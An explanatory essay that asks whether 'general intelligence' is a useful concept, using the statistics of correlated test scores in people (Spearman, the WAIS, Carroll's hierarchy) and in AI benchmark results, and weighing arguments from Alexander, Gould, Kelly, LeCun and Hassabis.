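# Is general intelligence a useful concept? The evidence from correlated test scores in people and AI systems

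## The question and the statistics behind it

General intelligence is a supposed capacity that helps with all mental tasks, unlike a talent for one kind, such as drawing or mental arithmetic. The main evidence for it is that people who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well on number problems, shape puzzles and memory tests. The British psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in a 1904 paper, which also introduced the statistical method of factor analysis, according to Revelle's *Charles Spearman* (2014). Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, show a similar pattern. Developers test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks in areas such as mathematics, programming and science, and models that score well on one benchmark mostly score well on others.

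Do these correlations justify the phrase "general intelligence"? People call someone strong because those who can lift heavy weights also tend to have a firm grip, and the word isn't mysterious. "Intelligent" may work the same way. Or it may also imply, without support from the correlations, that a single thing inside the person or machine produces all the good scores.

### Two meanings of "general"

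Much of the disagreement comes from the word "general", which has two senses. It can mean breadth, the ability to do many different things. It can also mean that abilities are positively correlated across test-takers, so those who are better at one task tend to be better at the rest. Psychologists use the word in this correlational sense, as Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. AI researchers have argued about "artificial general intelligence" largely without reference to the psychologists' work.

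The correlation between test scores does not measure how broad the test-takers' abilities are. If a hundred chess programs took separate tests of openings, tactics and endgames, their scores would probably correlate strongly, even though the programs can only play chess. A hundred identical copies of a machine that can do anything a person can do would show no correlation, because their scores would not differ. Chollet (2019) raises the same doubt about people in *On the Measure of Intelligence*: the ability at the top of the human hierarchy might be general in some absolute sense, or it might only be broader than the abilities below it and still fairly specialised.

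Breadth needs its own measure. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, start with the simplest one, a model's average performance over a whole environment of tasks. This average presupposes no hidden property called intelligence, and they argue that evaluators of AI should keep breadth and drop the hidden property. But agents with the same average can differ in generality. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, describe two agents that both average 0.625 on six tasks. One reliably solves the easy items and fails the hard ones. The other succeeds and fails at every level of difficulty, and gets every item in one subject wrong. They consider the first agent more general, even though its scores vary far more from task to task. They plot an agent's success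 against difficulty, then define its capability as the area under the curve and its generality as the reciprocal of the curve's spread. An agent that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it is as general as its capability allows. Dhar and colleagues eventually adopt this measure too.

Researchers can calculate generality in this sense for a single agent if they have a measure of difficulty that does not depend on how other agents perform. Generality in the correlational sense is defined only for a group of agents.

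### Summary, prediction and cause

"Useful" needs the same treatment as "general", because a single score can be useful in three quite different ways.

The concept of general intelligence can be useful as a summary of test scores, judged by how much of the full table someone could rebuild from one number per test-taker. It can also be useful for predicting results that weren't used to construct that number, such as a new test, exam grades, job performance or a benchmark that appears next year. Finally, it can refer to a cause, a real property of the test-taker that would raise all the scores if it were raised.

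van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, illustrate the difference between a cause and a summary with thermometers and economic indexes. Put a batch of mediocre thermometers in many different places and their readings will correlate, because the temperature of each place drives all the readings there. An economic index also stands for many correlated numbers, but it is only a digest of them. It may help forecast next year's employment, and still nobody thinks the index pushes up the figures that go into it. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, a 2021 review, most researchers read the common element in intelligence tests the way one reads temperature, as a real attribute that causes the scores.

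A real cause of test scores can also be a poor summary of them. A bad night's sleep presumably lowers performance on most tests, but knowing how each person slept would help little in reconstructing a table of their scores.

The general factor, or g, is the single statistical dimension that best accounts for what a set of tests has in common. A general ability would be a real capacity that produces that factor. Krakauer draws the same distinction between "psychometric" and "psychological" g. Several theories explain how test scores could correlate, and so yield the factor, without any general ability. Van der Maas and colleagues complain that thousands of publications use the factor without explaining what it is. The complaint seems fair against anyone who offers g as an explanation, but it applies less to an employer or a benchmark analyst who only wants a forecast.

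### What a correlation amounts to

The correlation between two tests, written r, runs from −1 to 1. To calculate it, researchers convert each score into the number of standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) it falls above or below the test's average. They then multiply each person's two numbers together and average the products. If people who are above average on one test are mostly above average on the other, most of the products are usually positive, and so is r.

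Researchers often square r and talk about "variance explained", which is 25% when r is 0.5. Few people can picture that. A more concrete reading is to pick two people at random and ask how often the one who does better on the first test also does better on the second. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve in two dimensions), the probability is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. At r = 0 this is 50%, a coin toss. At 0.2 it is 56%, at 0.5 it is 67%, at 0.8 it is 80% and at 0.9 it is 86%. So even a correlation of 0.5 leaves one pair in three where the order flips from one test to the other.

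### From many correlations to one factor

With more than two tests, the correlations go into a square table called the correlation matrix. Five tests have 10 distinct correlations among them and twelve tests have 66. When all of them are positive, psychologists speak of a positive manifold. Here is an example from the statistician Cosma Shalizi, taken from Shalizi (2007), *g, a Statistical Myth*:

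| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 1.000 | 0.399 | 0.683 | 0.774 | 0.241 |
| Test 2 | 0.399 | 1.000 | 0.403 | 0.251 | 0.002 |
| Test 3 | 0.683 | 0.403 | 1.000 | 0.823 | 0.336 |
| Test 4 | 0.774 | 0.251 | 0.823 | 1.000 | 0.665 |
| Test 5 | 0.241 | 0.002 | 0.336 | 0.665 | 1.000 |

Two techniques can summarize a table like this. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across test-takers, with the overall size of the weights held fixed. This sum is the first principal component, and its share of the total variance is a common measure of how well one number can represent all the tests. Because the component is a sum of the scores themselves, it includes everything that affects them, even luck on the day or a skill that helps on only one test.

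Factor analysis models each test score as a combination of a few unobserved factors, which several tests share, plus a remainder specific to that test. The analyst then chooses the factors that best account for the correlations between tests. A test's loading on a factor measures how strongly the two are related, and when there is only one factor, the loading is the correlation between them.

Shalizi's computer had picked the correlations in the table above at random, so no underlying abilities produced them. He simulated the scores of 1,000 test-takers from the table and fitted a single factor. The five loadings were 0.78, 0.28, 0.81, 1.00 and 0.67, and the factor accounted for 56% of the variance. These would be respectable figures for an intelligence test. The first principal component of the table holds just under 60%. Over a thousand random tables of positive correlations, the average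 share was 47% with five tests and 43% with six. When he kept the correlations between 0 and 0.5, it was 29%.

The number of tests matters even when nothing else changes. Suppose that all pairs among k tests correlate at the same r. Each test contributes one unit of variance, so the total is k. The first component weights all the tests equally, and its variance equals the sum of any one row of the matrix, 1 + (k−1)r. Its share is therefore

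(1 + (k−1)r)/k

If every pair of tests has a correlation of r = 0.5, the first principal component accounts for 60% of the total variance with five tests and 54% with twelve. The common factor accounts for 50% in both cases, because each test has a loading of √0.5 (about 0.71) and the factor's share is the square of the loading. The component's share is larger by (1−r)/k, where k is the number of tests, because it also includes some variance specific to single tests. With five uncorrelated tests, the first component would still account for 20%.

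Shares from short and long sets of tests are therefore not directly comparable, and neither are shares from components and factors. Krakauer gives 40–60% as the typical share for the first component of human tests, while Shalizi puts the typical share for g at around a third. Krakauer also finds that the first component holds 90% of the variance across five AI benchmarks, and compares this with the human figure. The small number of benchmarks explains little of the gap. By the formula, 90% on five tests corresponds to a common correlation of 0.875, so the share on a very long list would be about 87.5%. A short list raises the share substantially only when correlations are weak.

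Correlations in real tables are also less uniform than this. Take six tests, three verbal and three spatial, that correlate at 0.6 within each kind and at 0.3 across kinds. Explaining the higher correlations within each kind requires group factors, meaning dimensions that only some of the tests share. In one solution that reproduces the table exactly, a general factor accounts for 30% of the variance, a verbal and a spatial factor together account for another 30%, and the remaining 40% is specific to the individual tests. The first principal component accounts for 52%, so treating that figure as the size of the general factor would overstate it by more than two thirds.

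A verbal ability and a spatial ability that correlate at 0.5, with no general factor, also reproduce the same table exactly. Shalizi (2015) explains in *Factor Models in Statistics* that replacing a set of factors with linear recombinations of them can give exactly the same distribution of scores, so we cannot choose between the sets from the scores alone. Psychologists who prefer a hierarchy would factor the correlation between the two abilities in turn, which puts a general factor back above them. Revelle credits this approach with the revival of Spearman's g. The general factor is an optional addition to the model, because the two abilities correlate at 0.5 with or without it.

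### Why the weights are always positive

In the examples so far, every test has a positive weight on the first component. The Perron-Frobenius theorem, a result in linear algebra, guarantees this for any matrix whose entries are all positive.

When all the correlations are positive, the weights that give the largest variance can't include both positive and negative ones. To get the variance of a weighted sum of tests, multiply the two weights in each pair of tests by each other and by the tests' correlation, then add up the results, counting each test's pairing with itself. If some weights are positive and others negative, making the negative ones positive raises the variance without changing the size of any weight, because the products of a positive and a negative weight used to subtract from the total and now add to it. Shalizi gives a matching argument for factor models, showing that if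 all the correlations are positive, one can always choose the factors so that the largest correlates positively with every test.

If a researcher has already reported a positive manifold, reporting that every test loads positively on the first factor repeats the same finding and adds no evidence for a general ability.

Shalizi takes this as grounds for calling g a myth, but the theorem shows less than that. It does not guarantee that the correlations are positive. If abilities had traded off against each other, with time spent on words reducing skill with numbers, some correlations would have been negative. The theorem also doesn't determine how large the first component is. Shalizi concedes this point but thinks it matters little, because random positive correlations so often produce a large first component as well. Data can also refute a model with only one factor, because such a model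 implies that no two tests remain correlated once the factor is subtracted.

### A factor describes a population

All of these quantities come from differences between test-takers. If everyone in a sample had the same scores, there would be no general factor, however clever they all were. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore call g "populational", meaning it is a feature of the sample and not of any agent in it. Van der Maas and colleagues warn against the common mistake of inferring a single intelligence module in the brain from a single factor for the differences between people.

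Test scores can correlate differently across people than they do within one person over time. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (2020), Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues had 101 adults aged 20 to 31 do nine tasks of memory and mental speed on about 100 different days. They calculated one set of correlations across people and another for each person across days, then summarized the first component of each set with an index that reaches 3 when all nine tasks carry equal weight. The index was 2.93 across people. Within one person it averaged 2.08, and it dropped to 1.06 after the researchers removed slow trends such as improvement with practice. With trends removed, equations built from the differences between people predicted daily scores on almost all the tasks no better than guessing the person's own average. The correlations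 between daily scores also varied from person to person.

Daily swings in a person's scores are small and may come from things like mood and motivation, so none of this makes the factor between people spurious. But it does mean that we can't use correlations across many people to infer how one person's mind is organised.

The drop from 2.08 to 1.06 points to a second problem. Before the effect of practice was removed, scores tended to be lower in the early days and higher in the later ones, and this shared drift made the tasks look more closely related. Mixing very different test-takers has the same effect. Across a primary school, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. If two tests are uncorrelated within each of two equally large groups, but one group averages D standard deviations higher on both tests, the correlation across the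 pooled groups is D²/(4 + D²). A gap of two standard deviations therefore produces r = 0.5.

Narrowing the population lowers the correlation. If two tests correlate at 0.5 in everyone, then among people in the top half on the first test the correlation is only about 0.33. Psychologists call this problem restriction of range. Spearman knew about it, and Revelle lists it among his reasons for dismissing some earlier studies that had found no correlations. Each figure is correct for its own population, and which one matters depends on whom one wants to compare.

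Choosing a population is unusually awkward for AI because the test-takers are successive products, and their makers design each one to beat the last. Krakauer notes that early models are bad at everything and late models are good at everything, which inflates the correlations. His 90% figure comes from 19 models, ranging from a July 2023 Llama model to reasoning models released after September 2024. The figure is accurate for that collection, but it partly measures how fast the whole field improved over that period. It doesn't show whether, of two models released in the same month, the one better at mathematics is also likely to be better at writing code.

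## The argument that correlated abilities justify the word "intelligence"

Everyday words for abilities also rest on correlations, and hardly anyone objects to them. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander built a defence of "intelligence" on this observation in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He was replying to a complaint on Twitter that warnings of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, require Platonism. A Platonist about intelligence would hold that it exists as a pure essence, apart from anything that clever people or machines do. Alexander thinks the word needs much less than that. His argument runs:

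1. Concepts are bundles of useful correlations.
2. "Strength" is a useful concept because the many claims packed into it mostly stand or fall together.
3. Mental abilities hang together about as closely as physical ones.
4. So "intelligence" is useful in the same way as "strength".

In his example, "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" stands for a list of smaller claims: Tyson could lift heavier weights, would beat her at boxing and wrestling, and has a better grip. Each claim can be divided endlessly by how and when it is tested, so speakers need a short word for them all. The word doesn't work for comparing Tyson with Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might win at boxing while the other lifts more. To insist that Tyson was objectively stronger would overextend the concept. Similarly, Einstein is plainly more intelligent than a toddler, but there may be no objective answer to whether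 he was smarter than Beethoven.

The size of the gap matters more than one might expect. Take two tests that correlate at 0.72, which is the figure Alexander quotes for the verbal and maths sections of the SAT, the American college admissions test (he sets it beside 0.76 for grip strength in the two hands). Suppose the scores follow a joint normal distribution and one person is D standard deviations ahead of another on the first test. The probability that the same person also leads on the second is

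Φ(rD/√(2(1−r²)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. For a lead of a quarter of a standard deviation this is 57%, barely better than a coin toss. It is 77% for one standard deviation, 93% for two and 99% for three. The same correlation makes the word nearly worthless for close pairs and very safe for distant ones.

Alexander also says people should abandon the word "strength" if arm strength turned out to have nothing to do with grip strength, and neither had anything to do with winning fights. He doesn't say how weak the correlations could get before that point, and his own example can be read as showing either a weak link or a strong one. Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, scored 135 on an IQ test, about the 99th percentile. Alexander thinks it is right to marvel both that the best chess player on earth scored no higher and that a man known only for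 chess scored so high.

### What the shorthand commits a speaker to

"Bundle of useful correlations" is a loose definition of a concept. Shoe size and vocabulary correlate among primary school children, but nobody needs a word for the pair. "Strength" is easier to justify as a concept because people can explain roughly why its parts go together. Alexander's explanations include age, testosterone and athletes' habit of training all their muscles. For intelligence, he lists schooling, childhood nutrition, lead exposure, practice at taking tests, dementia, genes and features of the brain such as its size.

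Alexander's argument would hold even if none of these many causes mattered much on its own. It therefore supports intelligence as a summary and, to some extent, as a predictor, but it leaves open whether there is a general ability. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten asked what belief in g commits anyone to beyond the likelihood that different mental skills have common causes. Alexander's account commits them to nothing more, which is why it is easy to defend.

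His argument is weaker when he extends it beyond people. He writes that humans do better than chimps, cows and fish on both sections of the SAT, and that GPT-4 does better than GPT-2 on both, so the principle seems to hold for people, animals and artifacts alike. But fish score nothing on either section, so pooling them with students guarantees a high correlation however the two scores are related among the students, just as pooling six-year-olds with eleven-year-olds does.

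A correlation of 0.72 across students also isn't evidence about machines. Lead exposure and schooling don't vary among language models. Nearly everyone has a working long-term memory, a language and some control over their limbs, and most people can see, but an AI system can lack any of these entirely. A chess engine can't read a paragraph and a translation program can't play chess, so there is no reason to expect a positive manifold across all the software that anyone calls AI.

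The case is better for general-purpose models, because they share a basic design and differ greatly in how much computation and data went into them. Alexander relies on this later in his post, when he argues that a bigger network with a cleverer arrangement and more training data will do better on a very wide range of tasks. He supports this with what the computer scientist Richard Sutton named the Bitter Lesson, the finding that adding computation and data keeps beating attempts to program human understanding into a system by hand. This causal claim about training may well be true, but it needs its own evidence, and the usefulness of the word "intelligence" isn't evidence for it.

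### Does the shorthand support an "intelligence explosion"?

Alexander illustrates an intelligence explosion with a box of steroids whose lid is so tight that only a very strong person can open it. Whoever opens it becomes stronger still. Similarly, a machine better than people at designing chips could help build bigger machines. He claims only that the idea is coherent, and says that whether it will happen is a separate matter.

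He is right about coherence, but the steroid box gives its owner one boost, and in an explosion each boost must make the next one possible. Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds an amount a to a machine's ability, and each later round adds q times as much as the round before. If q is below 1, the total gain can never exceed a/(1−q). That limit is twice the first gain when q is 0.5 and ten times when q is 0.9. If q is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Readers of Astral Codex Ten were in effect disagreeing about q. One expected AI to improve at a rate proportional to the intelligence applied to it, which gives exponential growth. Another, who had worked in drug development, recalled that discoveries in that field slowed almost to a stop even as the techniques improved.

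The correlations don't determine q or provide a unit in which ability could grow without limit. People talk sensibly about strength without supposing that anyone could be infinitely strong. The feedback loop requires a machine that gets better at building machines, whether or not it also gets better at writing poetry, so the loop doesn't depend on general intelligence. General ability would affect how far the gains spread to other tasks.

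### Reification

The best-known objection to g comes from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, whose 1981 book *The Mismeasure of Man* accused intelligence researchers of reification, or turning an abstraction into a thing. In passages reprinted in *The Mismeasure of Man (commentary by J.B. Carroll)* (Carroll, 1995), Gould complains that psychologists took a "nebulous, socially defined concept" and gave it a place in the brain and a single number for ranking people. He adds that g is fully consistent with opposite explanations, such as inborn mental power or a comfortable childhood, and that it disappears or shrinks greatly when analysts rotate the factors, replacing them with recombinations that fit equally well.

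Gould objects to the cause inferred from the correlations. Rotating the factors doesn't change any of the correlations, so it can't count against a concept that rests only on them. Alexander even agrees with Gould about rankings, since in his advice on Tyson and Schwarzenegger he warns against treating strength as a thing in itself.

John B. Carroll, a psychologist who spent much of his career on factor analysis, replied that his colleagues don't think of factors as physical things. He wrote that a factor is at most a "source of variance", and that the idea that it causes anything is a hypothesis for later research to test. This answers the charge against factor analysis as a method. But Gould had some reason to worry about how psychologists talk, because "source" already implies a cause, and Carroll goes on to compare factors with gravity and mass, which physicists treat as real and causal.

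A letter to The New York Review of Books tried to answer Gould by citing work in which reaction times and the brain's electrical responses to simple stimuli correlated highly with IQ. Such results would add surprising items to the set of correlated measures, but they wouldn't show that the correlations have a single cause, because something like poor health could both slow a person's reactions and lower their test scores.

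An essay in The New Atlantis repeats Gould's complaint and extends it to AI. Its postscript accepts that people who are good at some mental tasks tend to be good at others, and that IQ tests predict results in many social settings, but says neither fact undermines the essay. That is correct if the essay is arguing that intelligence isn't a single thing in the head, but it would be wrong if the essay were arguing that the word isn't useful.

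AI researchers have similar disputes. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, place researchers on a spectrum from realism to pluralism. Realists believe that one universal process underlies all intelligence and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists believe in many kinds of intelligence that share no common standard. The paper treats the statement "X is more intelligent than Y" as a sign of realism, but Alexander makes such statements without assuming a universal process, so they don't require realism. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem with strict pluralism too. If every way of thinking that suits its environment counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species qualifies and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

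Dhar and colleagues argue against a hidden "intelligence" in machines with a thought experiment about engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. One engineer aims for good average performance and gets a robot whose internal representation transfers flexibly between the games. Another postulates a hidden "athletic intelligence" and fails, because the three games make incompatible demands on the design. Dhar and colleagues stipulate both outcomes rather than test them. An internal representation that serves all three games also looks a lot like the hidden property that the example was meant to show is unnecessary.

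### Many dimensions

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence is not one dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. A squirrel remembers where it left thousands of acorns and a calculator outdoes any person at arithmetic, yet neither is smarter than a person overall. He compares minds to symphonies, which differ in pitch, tempo and instruments as well as loudness.

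*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but argues that two intelligences can still be compared whenever one leads on every dimension. Playing center field in baseball, for example, takes running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting. Every major-league center fielder is better than the blogger at each of these skills, and so is far better at the position overall.

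How often one person beats another on every skill depends on how strongly the skills are correlated. If two people picked at random are compared on five unrelated skills, one of them leads on all five only 6% of the time. If every two skills correlate at 0.5 and the scores are jointly normal, the figure is 33%. (For k such skills it is exactly 2/(k+1).) A general word can therefore be useful even if Kelly is right about dimensions, provided that the dimensions are positively correlated. But he also says that they trade off, so that a mind that does everything "can't do everything as well" as specialised ones.

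### No system is good at everything

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then about to leave Meta, made a stronger version of that claim on a podcast in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only seem general to themselves. He thinks humans play chess badly, for example, because they lack the memory to search through enough moves. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that brains are general because, like a Turing machine (the standard idealised computer), they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing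 that a brain evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They write that even if brains approximate Turing machines, real brains have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since programs that easily beat him are not hard to write. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, a proof that no learning method is best for every problem. For example, among all possible sequences of zeros and ones that begin 0101, half continue with 0 and half with 1, so every rule for guessing the next digit is right half the time on average. A rule can do better only if some sequences are more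 likely than others.

Hassabis and LeCun disagree less than their language suggests, because both accept that finite systems specialise. Hassabis sets a low bar for "general", while LeCun sets one that no finite system could meet. If Hassabis required only the ability to compute anything computable, and not the ability to learn it, an ordinary laptop would qualify. LeCun also expects machines to eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, as commenters noted under *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, so part of the disagreement is over the name. Goldfeder and colleagues propose a new name, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", and would measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks.

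Abilities can have strong positive correlations even when breadth is limited, including by strict trade-offs. For example, suppose three developers have budgets of 10, 20 and 30, and each builds two models. One model gets 40% of the budget for maths and 60% for writing, and the other gets the reverse. Each score equals the amount spent on it. Between two models from the same developer, every point gained in maths is a point lost in writing. Across all six models, however, the two scores correlate at 0.56, because larger budgets raise both.

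Specialisation can still weaken the correlations when developers with similar resources pursue different goals. This may be happening. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) cites Krakauer's analysis of 39 models, in which the first component's share of the variance fell from as much as 92% to about 64% as models that specialise in reasoning appeared. The word "intelligence" would be worthless if the skills were unrelated, but a share of 64% across 14 benchmarks is still far higher than unrelated skills would produce.

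### What a test of machine intelligence should target

The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argue in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that nobody knows which tests would measure a language model's thinking, because nobody knows what that thinking is for. This doubt is separate from breadth and the size of the correlations. Psychologists have some idea which abilities to look for in people and other apes. Apes cooperate and compete with one another, for example, so it makes sense that they would keep track of what others know and want, and tests of that skill correlate. Language models have no such history. The two philosophers don't conclude that machines lack intelligence, since a property can exist before anyone can measure it, as temperature did before thermometers.

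Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argued partly that tests of machines don't correlate well enough to suggest a common ability, and Krakauer's results have since weakened that argument. They are still right that a correlation between two benchmarks doesn't show what either one measures in a machine. But the same is true of tests in people, so they are too quick to infer that human tests measure one thing because the scores correlate. Alexander can use "intelligence" as shorthand without that inference, just as people could tell who was strong long before they knew how muscles work.

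Their objection is strongest against the headlines that gave GPT-4 an IQ of 150. When a person scores 150, psychologists can estimate how well that person will do at other things, because they have tested many people and know how the scores correlate. Those correlations are across people, so psychologists can't use them to make the same estimates for a language model.

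## Correlations among people's scores on mental tests

### Spearman's schoolchildren

The record of how test scores correlate across people begins with *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (Spearman, 1904), a small study of 123 people, most of them pupils at a village school in Berkshire and at a preparatory school that sent its boys to Harrow. Spearman tested their senses by having them judge which of two notes from a plucked wire was higher, which of two grey cards was darker and which of two identical-looking weights was heavier. He looked for the smallest difference each person could judge correctly about eight times in ten. To measure intelligence, he used exam rankings, with and without an adjustment for age, and other people's opinions of how clever or sensible each child was.

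At the preparatory school he had rankings in four school subjects and in musical talent, as well as the pitch test. They correlated as follows:

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

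All 15 correlations are positive, but Spearman was more impressed by their order. The numbers never rise across a row or down a column, except that maths correlates slightly more with music than with pitch. A subject that correlates strongly with one of the others correlates strongly with all of them.

A single shared factor would produce this pattern. If two tests are related only through the factor, their correlation is the product of their loadings on it. So if we divide a third subject's correlation with Classics by its correlation with English, that subject's loading cancels out, and the ratio should be the same for every subject. The ratios are 1.24 for French, 1.09 for maths, 1.22 for pitch and 1.24 for music. The fit is good, probably better than we should expect from this sample. The pitch figures come from only 22 boys who took music lessons, and in a sample that small, a correlation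 of 0.66 is compatible with a true value from about 0.33 to 0.85.

Spearman also thought that measurement errors hid how closely abilities were related, so he devised a correction that divides the correlation between two measures by √(ab), where a and b are the correlations of each measure with a repeat of itself. To check it, he had a man and a woman shoot at numbered bands on a target. The man's hits correlated at 0.74 from one round to the next, the woman's at 0.36, and his with hers at 0.52. The formula turns 0.52 into 1.00, which is the correct value because both had aimed at the same series of bands.

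For the village children, the same formula raised the correlation between intelligence and sensory discrimination from 0.38 to slightly above 1, which is impossible, so noise must have contributed. Spearman nevertheless concluded that one common function explained everything that different mental activities had in common. He thought a few minutes of testing with the plucked wire indicated a child's brightness almost as well as rank in the arithmetic class did.

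Other researchers had already found much weaker correlations than Spearman did. Among Columbia University students, the average correlation between tests was only 0.09, which he blamed partly on university students being similar in ability. In his own data, two Latin exercises were more closely related to each other, and two French exercises to each other, than a single factor allowed. He calculated that about a quarter of what each pair had in common was specific to that pair.

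### A table from a modern test

The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, or WAIS, is probably the best-known intelligence test for adults. In a Scottish sample that took its revised edition, the 11 parts correlated like this (the column numbers refer to the numbered rows):

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Vocabulary | | | | | | | | | | |
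| 2 Similarities | 0.67 | | | | | | | | | |
| 3 Information | 0.72 | 0.59 | | | | | | | | |
| 4 Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.59 | | | | | | | |
| 5 Picture Arrangement | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.42 | | | | | | |
| 6 Block Design | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.43 | | | | | |
| 7 Arithmetic | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.44 | | | | |
| 8 Picture Completion | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.30 | | | |
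| 9 Digit Span | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.23 | | |
| 10 Object Assembly | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.14 | |
| 11 Digit Symbol | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

The highest correlation is 0.72, between Vocabulary (defining words) and Information (general knowledge). Both tests depend on what a person has read and remembered, so it isn't surprising that they are closely related. If we pick two people at random, the one who scores higher on Vocabulary also scores higher on Information about 76% of the time. The lowest correlation is 0.14, between Digit Span (repeating strings of numbers) and Object Assembly (putting a cut-up figure back together). For these two tests, the person who scores higher on one also scores higher on the other about 54% of the time. The average of all 55 correlations is 0.42,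 which corresponds to about 64%.

The first principal component of this table accounts for 48% of the variance, and a single common factor would account for about 43%. Researchers usually estimate that g accounts for 40 to 50%, so the table is typical.

The table also shows group factors. The first four parts, all verbal, correlate with one another at 0.64 on average. Block Design and Object Assembly, which both involve fitting shapes together, correlate at 0.58, although a single factor fitted to the table predicts a correlation below 0.4.

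### Carroll's hierarchy

Exceptions like the Latin and French exercises turned out to be common, and by 1927 Spearman had reluctantly accepted group factors. The best-known attempt to organise these factors is John Carroll's 1993 book *Human Cognitive Abilities*, which reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data. Carroll factored the tests in each set, then factored the correlations among the resulting factors, and arrived at three levels. The bottom level has many narrow abilities, such as spelling or memory for digits. The middle level has a few broad abilities, including reasoning about unfamiliar problems, acquired knowledge, visual processing and speed. These also correlate, so he placed g at the top.

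Psychologists later combined this scheme with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. Although the model bears his name, Horn never accepted its top level, the general factor. He called it a hodgepodge of distinct abilities whose make-up depends on which tests a researcher includes. Carroll conceded part of this, writing that the abilities underneath a general factor give it its colour or flavour.

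### Do different tests lead to the same g?

If Horn was right, general factors from different sets of tests should disagree. *Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) checked this with 436 adults, mostly twins raised apart and their spouses and relatives. They had taken three batteries (sets of tests offered as a package), with 42 tests in all. One battery emphasised inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, another emphasised nonverbal reasoning and patterns, and the third was the WAIS. No task appeared in two batteries in the same form. The researchers derived a general factor from each battery separately, and the correlations between the three factors were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

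These correlations are between factors, with measurement error and skills specific to single tests removed, so people's total scores would correlate less strongly. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each test-maker creates an arbitrary g.

Agreement between the general factors of different test batteries is weaker evidence that g is a single ability, because two batteries can agree simply by sampling the same range of skills. If people had only two correlated abilities, verbal and spatial, and two publishers each wrote a battery with half its tests of each kind, the general factors of the two batteries would correlate perfectly.

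A replication with narrower tests fits this reading. *Still just 1 g* (2008) covered 500 Dutch seamen who took five batteries, with many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones. The general factors correlated at 0.95 or more, except when one came from the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four very similar pattern puzzles. Those correlations fell as low as 0.77. In *Are the general factors from different child and adolescent intelligence tests the same?*, Floyd, Reynolds and colleagues (2013) compared six tests for young people and found three correlations above 0.95 and two others of 0.89 and 0.92. General factors are therefore mostly very similar across broad batteries, but less similar when one battery is narrow.

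Johnson and colleagues also listed how strongly each of their 42 tests loaded on g. A test of working out relationships from a family tree had the highest loading, 0.85, and the three vocabulary tests loaded at 0.81 or 0.82. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a pattern test that many psychologists regard as the purest measure of g, loaded at only 0.67. The lowest loading was 0.31, for tracing a path through a grid of dots. Johnson and colleagues estimate that g accounts for perhaps half of the differences in mental ability, and they warn against treating the other half as noise, since some of it correlates across test batteries.

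### Outside rich Western countries

Much of this evidence comes from Europe and North America, where schools are fairly similar and people are used to tests. Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, searched for data from poorer, non-Western countries and found 97 samples with 52,340 people. The first round of analysis produced a single factor in 71 samples. The other 26 mostly produced several factors, but a second round found one general factor above the rest in 23 of them, bringing the total to 94 of the 97 samples. The first factor accounted for 45.9% of the variance on average, about the same as in Western samples.

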